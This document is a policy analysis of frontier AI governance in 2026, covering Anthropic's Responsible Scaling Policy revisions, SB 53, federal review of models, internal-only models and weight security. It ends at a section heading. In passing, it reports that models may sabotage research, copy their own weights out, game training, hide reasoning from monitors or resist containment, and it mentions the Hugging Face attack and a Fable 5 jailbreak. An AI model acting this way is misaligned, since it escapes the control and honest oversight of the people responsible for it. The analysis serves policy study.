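Anthropic's older policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the protections weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It also made protection at roughly RAND's SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry rather than one of Anthropic's own commitments.

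The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives for the change is that one company can't control the total risk. If a careful developer paused and the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the strictest protections might be impossible without their help.

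Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and openly withdrew the promise instead.

A further reason, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause.

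Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance organisation GovAI, at first criticised Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They also worried that the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks would treat the change as permission to weaken them.

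But Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to cover any case where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Some people felt misled when they learned of these exceptions, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause, and concluded that it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow.

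Anthropic did not remove any protection already in place. It said the old policy had led it to develop better filters for dangerous content, which is some evidence that a precise promise can work as intended. However, this is the company's own assessment, and it concerns a level of protection that Anthropic found practical.

### What replaced it

Version 3 replaces the pause commitment with requirements to disclose more. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers its public models and some internal ones, estimates the overall risk and explains why the benefits justify it. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, but the goals aren't binding.

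Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader couldn't judge the report's conclusions. None of Anthropic's models met the "highly capable" condition in February, although the company was already running trial reviews. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove. They suggest that it also promise minimum staffing or spending for its goals.

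Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Stricter or looser? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April) | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; adds that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 (April) | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
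| 3.3 (May) | Extends the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to attacks about as harmful as COVID-19, but only counts models that can replace scarce experts | Mixed |
| 3.4 (July) | Requires Anthropic to disclose that it has removed material; guarantees the full report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Mixed |

Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for automated AI research again. This change may matter most, because that threshold determines which models count as "highly capable". Under the new wording, a model that made research much faster than it would otherwise be would not cross the threshold if other factors kept the overall pace steady. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. That aim is coherent, and nothing suggests that the company was trying to avoid a review, but Anthropic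 can redefine the condition that would make a review compulsory.

These revisions are weak evidence that fines lead companies to weaken their promises. Version 3.0 came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and handles its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Rewriting the voluntary policy probably did little, therefore, to reduce Anthropic's legal risk.

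Keeping two documents lets a company set ambitious goals in one without risking a fine for missing them. The company can also keep the legally binding document modest while the public pays attention to the other. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own definitions of risks such as loss of control. A state that wants to enforce a promise first has to establish which document contains it.

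### Promises to the White House

Companies also made vague promises when they did not risk a fine. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to keep unreleased model weights safe. Almost any spending would count as investing, so the commitment was very hard to break.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On the commitment to secure model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

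A company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero, and developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details from attackers. The result therefore shows that outsiders had almost no way to check whether the eleven companies had kept the promise, not that those companies left their weights unprotected.

### A model of promises with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues are more optimistic about voluntary promises, provided that breaking them has consequences. In their model, two teams race to develop an AI system and win a prize, *B*. A team can take precautions, which costs money and slows it down, or skip them and work *s* times as fast. A team that skips them has probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing its winnings. Teams tend to copy whichever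 strategy earns the most.

Two careful teams earn *B* between them. In the same time, two careless teams earn *s*(1 − *p*)*B* on average, because they finish races faster but sometimes lose everything. The teams are therefore better off careless when *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% if careless teams work 1.5 times as fast.

When the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% in this case, teams learn to be careful without any rule. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would earn more if both were careful, but carelessness spreads because a careless team usually beats a careful one.

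Penalizing all careless work can solve the problem in the middle range. But if the penalty is easy to impose and highly effective, it also discourages risks below 33%, which are worth taking in the model. Han and colleagues instead let the teams agree in advance to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both teams accept, and neither is punished for refusing. If a team then breaks the agreement, the other team or an outside institution slows it down.

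In the simulations, most teams openly took risks when the risk was low and were careful when it was higher. At intermediate levels of risk, refusing to promise brought little advantage, because teams willing to commit also skipped precautions when facing a rival that refused. When punishing a cheat slowed the punishing team as much as it slowed the cheat, some teams made the promise and broke it.

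SB 53 lacks the feature that makes refusal unattractive. Each developer writes its framework alone, so a developer that makes demanding promises may have to compete with one that promised very little. The model also leaves out most of the problems in the real cases, because it assumes that teams promise either full precautions or nothing, that they can't reword the promise during the race, and that a breach is always visible.

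The model's most serious omission is harm to outsiders, since a disaster in it harms only the teams. If each disaster also did harm to the public worth ten times the prize, carelessness would benefit society only when the risk was below about 3%, instead of 33%. In that case, the freedom to refuse a promise is much harder to defend. The results are also purely theoretical, and nobody has tested them on AI companies.

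### Making precise promises less risky

A law could require more precise frameworks, for example by making every developer name the attackers its protections should stop, the copies of the weights they cover and the test that triggers each protection. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to name the attackers. If OpenAI had needed to name a test for long-range autonomy, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have been easier to resolve. But a precise commitment can still be easy to meet. Anthropic's exception for insiders would have satisfied a requirement to be precise, so a regulator that wants protection against insiders has to require it directly.

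Courts could also make vague wording less useful to developers. They often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If they did the same with frameworks, the state's chance of proving a breach of the vague promise in the example might rise from 5% towards 50%, which would remove most of the developer's advantage from vague wording. But courts tend to be more cautious when a law imposes a penalty, and they might interpret the wording in the developer's favor.

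Requiring advance notice would make it harder for developers to withdraw a promise just before it becomes difficult to keep. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days after making it. Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy no later than the day they take effect. Neither gives outsiders time to object before a change applies. A month's notice would have let them challenge the exception for insiders in advance. The notice requirement would also have to cover new interpretations, since OpenAI put its clarification in a system card and left its framework unchanged.

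Advance notice delays a change but doesn't prevent it, which is important because loosening a rule sometimes improves it. In 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring a full round of tests every three months because the schedule had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. If companies could never withdraw a bad promise, they would make fewer promises.

Developers can also make promises conditional on what rivals do, which reduces the fear of falling behind. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy contains several such promises. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay its work until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If all its relevant rivals have strong protections, it will match those protections, delaying its work if necessary.

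These promises apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. It expects to often lack enough information, so what it does without that evidence matters a great deal. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started with strong protections and let Anthropic lower them if rivals did less, while the new one starts with weaker protections and has Anthropic raise them if rivals do more. If every developer adopted the new approach and none could see what protections the others had, they might all stay at the weaker level, even if each would accept the stronger one as a common rule. Conditional promises would be much more useful if an outside body could verify each company's security.

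Finally, the law could punish concealment more heavily than a shortfall that the developer admits. In the example at the start, a developer that breaks its precise promise and stays quiet has a 50% chance of losing $10 million, an expected cost of $5 million. It will therefore stay quiet if admitting the breach costs the full $10 million, but come forward if admitting it costs only $2 million. The lower penalty also cuts the expected cost of making the precise promise from $1 million a year to $400,000, which gives the developer less reason to choose vague wording.

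Too much leniency toward admitted breaches would encourage developers to break promises on purpose. Suppose the protections behind this promise cost $2.4 million a year and an admitted breach costs $2 million. A developer that buys the protections still has a 20% chance of falling short, so it would pay $2.8 million on average. A developer that skips them and admits it would pay only $2 million. In this example, an admitted breach has to cost more than $3 million to make the protections worth buying, but less than $5 million to make honesty worthwhile.

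SB 53 separately prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so a developer that broke its framework and then lied about it could face two fines instead of one. But each fine is at most $1 million, and a developer that said nothing might avoid the second.

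## Rules triggered by release: keeping strong models inside the company

A developer can also leave its promises unchanged but avoid the event that triggers them, which for many duties is a release. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and the schedule for the federal review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is set by counting back from a planned release. A developer that keeps a model inside the company avoids both requirements and can still use the model.

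Suppose a new model would be worth $300 million to its developer as an internal research tool. Selling access would bring in another $200 million, but preparing the release would cost $120 million, so releasing the model would add $80 million. If a security requirement that costs $100 million to meet applies only to released models, the developer would be $20 million worse off releasing the model, so it keeps the model internal. If the requirement applied to any use of the model, the developer couldn't avoid the expense by keeping it internal, so it would release the model.

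A rule triggered by release therefore matters most for models that were barely worth releasing. A developer would still release a model that customers would pay $2 billion for.

### What can go wrong with an unreleased model

Keeping a model inside the company removes the danger that customers will misuse it. But METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release works for cars and toys, because they mainly endanger their buyers, but works poorly for AI. A powerful model can harm outsiders while only its developer has it. Thieves can copy the weights, and employees can misuse the model in secret. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines.

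A developer can stop its staff from misusing a model by switching off internal access, but the risk of theft remains because the weights are still stored. METR concedes that secrecy offers a little protection, because thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of.

An internal model can also help build its successor, so a problem in one model may carry over to the next, and fewer outsiders are in a position to notice. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations it has published, several of which appeared on the day the model was released, including those of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026. When a model has no release date, evaluators have no such occasion to publish an evaluation unless the developer invites them in.

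California's SB 53 covers part of this gap. It requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in their frameworks and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk. The public doesn't see those summaries, but they make the law less dependent on release than the federal scheme.

### From the Mythos warning to the GPT-5.6 preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and warned about its hacking ability. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the June order to this announcement. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. The president was due to sign an order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over worries about American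 competitiveness. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30.

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", so even a release to a handful of companies counts. But if a developer plans no release, there is no date from which to count back the 30 days, and the order doesn't restrict what the developer does with the model. The order also states that nothing in its section on covered models authorises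 a mandatory licence.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos with safeguards for general use. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

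The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on a rule that treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If the controlled technology was the model's weights, the rule would hardly affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. But it would apply to Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people the company needed to fix the flaw. Keeping a model inside the company therefore may not exempt a developer from this kind of control.

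Anthropic got both models back on 1 July, after 19 days. On 26 June, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that the government had asked for the limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it.

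### Two readings of the June directive

Both sides agree that someone found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, this turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government and others before launch. It had also said publicly that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

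David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a very different account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention any such request.

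Some evidence fits the view that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. It reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking ability, which is odd if that ability was the reason for the control. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the decision. But even the Center for American Progress, a sharp critic of the administration, acknowledged that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The restoration doesn't show what the motive was, because the government could have lifted the control after a repair or after realising it had overreacted.

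It is also unclear whether candour got Anthropic into trouble. Some people linked the trouble to the general warnings the company had volunteered about how dangerous its models were. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". But the White House seems to have learned of the particular flaw through Amazon, whose chief executive had raised concerns there, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Just Security cites.

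A developer that finds a flaw in its own model will act differently depending on which of the two accounts it believes. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost it $200 million. If it stays quiet, there is a 20% chance that a partner finds the flaw and tells the government, which then orders a withdrawal, so silence costs $40 million on average. If the developer believes the government overreacts to narrow flaws, it might put the chance of a withdrawal after its own report at 30%. Reporting would then cost $60 million on average, so it stays quiet. If it believes the government acts only against companies that refuse to make repairs, it might put the chance at 5%. Reporting would then cost $10 million on average, so it reports the flaw and fixes it.

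If enough partners test the model to raise the chance of discovery to 40%, staying silent has an expected cost of $80 million, and the developer reports the flaw even to a government it distrusts. But the developer can also lower that chance by giving fewer partners access. If it fears an arbitrary withdrawal, its safest course is to let nobody outside the company see the model.

Two weeks later, OpenAI briefed officials before the launch and accepted their request, which looks more like openness towards the government than silence. The Center for American Progress attributes this to an implicit threat. That is plausible, though OpenAI may also have agreed that the model needed a careful start. We can't tell from either explanation whether OpenAI left anything out of the briefing.

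### How far ahead the internal models are

Outsiders can measure the gap between two public models by running both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this and found that since January 2026 the best models whose weights anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. Outsiders can't run models that only employees can use, so the evidence on those is less complete.

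The most detailed look inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central estimate that capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

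Faster progress widens the gap between internal and public models even if developers hold models back for no longer than before. If the pace doubles, a model kept internal for three months is ahead by what used to be six months of progress. With METR's range, the lead would be about four to nine months.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check the estimate.

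Employees give a stronger but vaguer account. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both have models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

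The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. But some public evidence supports them. Mills points out that an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face attack.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with rules

The debates Mills describes are mostly about danger. Researchers worry that the models game their training and hide their reasoning from monitors, and a company could hesitate to sell such a model even if no law existed. Anthropic also restricted Mythos in April, before the order, so caution about release came before the federal scheme.

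Developers also have commercial reasons to keep strong models inside the company. In September, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. He added that higher productivity had let the team bring some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). Social media posts like this are partly advertising, but this one is at least evidence that an OpenAI manager considers early access valuable.

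In the example at the start, a developer whose exclusive use of the model was worth an extra $100 million would keep it inside the company even without a rule, because that is more than the $80 million in profit it would give up.

Releasing a model also takes a lot of work. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) lists filters for dangerous requests, user interfaces, agreements with cloud companies, legal review and extra training in skills that researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Serving a large model to millions of people also takes up chips that the research team wants. Patel expects the burdens of release to grow and the benefits to shrink as companies come to care more about building the next model than about selling the current one. He mentions fear of government among the burdens, so rules are a small part of his explanation.

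The GPT-5.6 preview is the only case in which a developer has said outright that the government changed its plans. The change delayed general release by 12 days, which is evidence that government pressure can slow a release. But OpenAI still gave some outsiders the model immediately, and nothing suggests that it considered keeping GPT-5.6 internal for good. The claim that a rule has led a developer to keep a model internal indefinitely is so far supported only by argument.

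Better evidence would separate the effect of rules from that of other motives. One sign would be a developer releasing a model in countries without the rule but withholding it where the rule applies, since danger and computing costs would be about the same in both. Another would be developers releasing several withheld models soon after a government drops a duty. Researchers could also check whether developers quickly release models just under the "covered" line and withhold those just over it, much as they look for clusters below compute lines. But the government's tests are classified, so only officials and developers know where the line is. The most direct evidence would be an internal document comparing the release plan with and without the rule.

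### Starting duties before release

If the problem is that release triggers the duty, one answer is an earlier trigger. The table shows the developer's gain, in millions of dollars, when the $100 million duty from the example is applied in several ways. The last column is for a riskier model that needs another $200 million of safeguards before customers can use it.

| Rule | Keep it inside | Use it and release it | Use and release a riskier model |
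|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 300 | 380 | 180 |
| Duty at release | 300 | 280 | 80 |
| Duty at first internal use | 200 | 280 | 80 |
| Research only with released models, with the same duty | 0 | 280 | 80 |

If the duty starts at first internal use, the developer goes back to releasing the ordinary model, because 280 is more than 200. The developer can still keep the riskier model inside the company, which is probably what most people would want, but has to protect it there.

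In January 2025, METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and secure their weights before training anything more powerful. Anthropic seems to accept the principle. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

It is hard to decide when internal use begins. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, and researchers have to run some of them to check whether training is going well. If every run counts as internal use, the duty covers many failed experiments and may delay the tests it is supposed to encourage. Exempting tests would let developers describe a lot of ordinary use as testing. Officials would also need a way to learn that an unreleased model exists, whereas they can see a public release.

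A narrower version restricts the use of a new model to help develop a more capable one. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, including required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Under the speed limit, a developer would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for this purpose.

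A wait like this might encourage release as a side effect. While the model can't work on its successor, some of the chips it would have used are free to serve customers.

Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The difference between 14 days and 90 is what one would expect from a company that bears the burden of waiting by itself and would like its rivals to share it.

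Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that domestic rules can't slow development for long enough. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. They favour a pause followed by an attempt at an international agreement. Their objection is to how much delay the rules can provide, and it would apply to any rule that one country adopts alone.

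### Regular risk reports

Regulators could ask for reports on a fixed schedule, which would avoid the argument about when use begins. Anthropic's risk reports already work roughly like this, and outsiders have reviewed the one for August 2026.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That is useful for outsiders to know, and a scheme that began at release might never have revealed it. But the review came in November, nearly four months after the date it described.

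Any periodic report has the weakness that developments go unreported until the next one is due. If progress has doubled in speed, as much changes in the six months between reports as used to change in a year, and a developer could train a model, use it to build another and retire it before the next report. A law could shorten the interval, or it could require an extra report after any large jump in capability, though someone would then have to decide what counts as large.

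The reviews also depend on terms that the company agrees to. A separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed the review to be published without redactions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Still, a company that can veto a review has some influence over how harsh the next one will be.

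*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the more basic objection that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring that risk. A legal duty to report might therefore produce carefully written reports that give regulators little to act on. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, would rather have companies and investigators publish the underlying evidence. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how much of that evidence a developer may refuse to share.

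### Allowing only released models in research

Patel proposes a stricter version of Amodei's waiting period. No developer could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. The public version could have safeguards and refuse to do frontier AI research. For example, Anthropic could have used Mythos internally as long as Fable was on sale.

The argument against keeping strong models inside the company is that a company that doesn't trust a model with its customers shouldn't trust that model to build a more powerful one either. A monitor that can't catch the model helping a customer make a weapon is unlikely to catch it planting flaws in the next model's training data. Governments and the public would also learn roughly what models the companies have if those models were released.

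This works better for some dangers than for others. If the model itself can't be trusted, a data centre full of unsupervised copies is probably the worst place for it, and Patel is right that safety for the public is the smaller problem. But release is the bigger risk if a model is dangerous because it obeys too readily, since it might give a terrorist real help and still be fairly safe in the hands of a few hundred vetted researchers.

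The bottom row of the table shows the rule's possible effect in that case. The developer no longer gains anything by keeping the riskier model inside the company, so it releases the model, which it would have kept inside under the other rules. This may be fine if the developer pays for the extra safeguards. But it could save $200 million by skimping on them, and the rule gives it a new reason to persuade itself that the safeguards are good enough.

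The exception for AI research also weakens the rule. If the public version refuses to do that work, even millions of users will learn very little about how the model behaves when it is building its successor.

The 90-day rule would also make decisions like the one on 12 June more consequential. The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days after Fable 5's release and gave no details of the flaw. Under the rule, the resulting suspension would have held up Anthropic's research as well as its sales.

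## Secrecy: effects on outside scrutiny, safety research and open models

A developer can keep a model inside the company and still let outsiders study it, but strong security makes that harder. Most protections for model weights limit who can reach them, what software can run near them or how much data can leave. Safety researchers need access, software and data, so these limits can slow research into whether a model is dangerous. Security also gives a company a respectable reason to withhold information it would rather not publish.

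### What each protection costs researchers

| Measure | How it protects the weights | How it can hinder research |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Leaves fewer employees to bribe or impersonate | Researchers who need to alter a model have to wait for someone else |
| Isolated network | Gives a thief no connection to send the weights through | Researchers can't easily bring in tools or take out large results |
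| Limits on outside software | Blocks attacks hidden in other people's code | Staff rewrite common tools or wait for approval |
| Vetting of staff and visitors | Screens out some spies | Some foreign researchers can't take part, and outside evaluators start late |
| Secrecy about the protections | Makes attackers work out the design for themselves | Outsiders can't judge whether the design is any good |

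The burden varies with the kind of research. Researchers don't need a model's weights to test it by asking it questions, but they need much more access to record its internal calculations or to retrain it and see whether an unwanted behavior goes away.

Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, and hardware limits the data leaving the isolated network to 2 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 1,000 days to take the whole model, while 500 researchers could each take out 2 megabytes of text a day and use only half the limit. But a researcher who records 10,000 internal values for each of a million words, at 2 bytes per value, ends up with 20 gigabytes, or ten days of the entire company's allowance. The researcher would have to analyse the recordings inside the network and take out a summary, which works only if the right tools are already there.

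A daily limit on outgoing data is much harder to apply to a public service. If 100 million customers each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day, the service sends out a terabyte daily, and a thief who could disguise the weights as answers might need only two days to steal them. This may be part of why the experts RAND consulted argued so heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits would stop theft with little inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

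Limits on outside software can also weaken security, because a replacement written inside the company has had very few users to find its bugs, while a popular public tool has had thousands. But isolation can make safety research safer. OpenAI's agents could not have attacked Hugging Face from a test network with no route to the internet.

Secrecy about test results and protections is harder to assess, because a company can have both good and bad reasons for it. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets or public safety, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Anthropic's fear of helping its rivals may have justified its redactions to METR's assessment, for example, but readers can't judge that without seeing the evidence.

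### What the highest level would demand

At SL5, the level meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, everyone near the weights would work under supervision, and guards would routinely inspect devices. The company would make its own software and hardware or get them from an extremely reliable source. Protection would match US government requirements for its most secret intelligence. If the isolated network developed a critical fault, engineers could not connect an outside device to find it, even if customers lost service in the meantime.

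RAND describes the burden on research qualitatively, saying that even SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, rejects some people's conclusion that security against the most capable states would slow AI research too much to be worth attempting, but also sets out the case for it. When the essay was written in early 2025, no leading developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A protection that slowed a company's research by, say, 50%, or that annoyed researchers enough to make them leave, would be untenable. Requiring security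 clearances for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

Brundage replies that a company doesn't have to protect everything to this standard. Almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, including most researchers, who can query or even retrain a model through an interface without receiving a copy. Brundage compares the weights to the private keys that secure online commerce. Companies keep the most valuable keys under extreme protection, and billions of people use the system every day without access to them.

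Under this argument, most algorithmic secrets, the methods for training better models, would go unprotected because an employee can pass one on in a sentence or two. A state that steals the methods and has enough chips can train a similar model, so protecting weights delays it but may not stop it. Guarding what leaves a network also doesn't protect the model from what enters it, such as training data that an attacker has corrupted.

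Even so, Brundage has the stronger argument. Those who argue that security is prohibitively expensive mostly assume that a company applies every measure to everybody, and RAND likewise says that restricted interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. The conflict remains when researchers have to look inside a model or change it in ways the interface's designers didn't expect. Much safety research requires this, so a company could protect its weights with little loss to its products and still lose a lot of safety work. Some people who favour the rule may also welcome slower development of more capable models.

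The technology was not ready when Brundage wrote. One important part is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine while working on it. Brundage reported that, by all accounts, the available versions could not handle models as large as those companies were selling. Brundage proposed public funding for this technology and for secure interface designs that any company could copy, which would reduce each developer's costs.

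### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models cannot meet a requirement to prevent copying of the weights, because anyone may download them. The requirement therefore bans open release unless it exempts open-weight models, but an exemption would let developers avoid the requirement by publishing their weights.

For example, suppose a small developer would earn $50 million more by selling access to a model than by publishing its weights, but guarding the weights as a security rule requires would cost $60 million. Without the rule, the developer keeps the weights private. If the rule exempts published weights, the developer does $10 million better by publishing them, so a rule meant to reduce the risk of theft gives everyone access to the weights.

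The leading developers earn far too much from their models to be tempted to publish them just to avoid security costs. This incentive matters more for companies slightly behind the frontier, which may already be undecided about publishing. No developer is known to have published a model for this reason, so the effect remains hypothetical.

Publishing a model's weights can exempt a developer from some security requirements. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. That requirement no longer covers weights once they are published, although other duties remain. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories commit to protecting a model until they securely delete its weights or make them available for download. The code also exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model from this commitment.

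The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took much the same approach. It would have required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and companies storing such weights abroad would have had to meet security conditions. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so nobody could observe whether exempting published weights encouraged developers to publish.

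These exemptions make sense because, as RAND points out, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Guarding a model also achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one, although a model that is weaker overall could still be more dangerous in one subject, such as biology.

RAND thinks that whether a developer may publish a model should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it. It would be a mistake to let the exemption decide this instead. A regulator could ask the same question before publication that it asks about theft. If a stolen copy would be dangerous enough to require SL3 protection, a free copy is at least as dangerous, and the developer shouldn't be able to escape the duty by publishing. A developer whose model would do little harm if stolen doesn't need expensive protection whether it publishes or not, so it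 has no incentive to publish just to avoid that expense.

Ending open release would hinder safety research. Researchers can study the internals of an open-weight model without asking a company's permission or signing its terms, and no company can revoke their access after an embarrassing result. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best public closed ones by about four months, which suggests that these researchers are working on fairly current systems. The short gap also suggests that guarding the weights of a public closed model keeps a given level of capability from thieves for only a few months, unless the companies that publish weights become more cautious.

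### Research on dangerous germs

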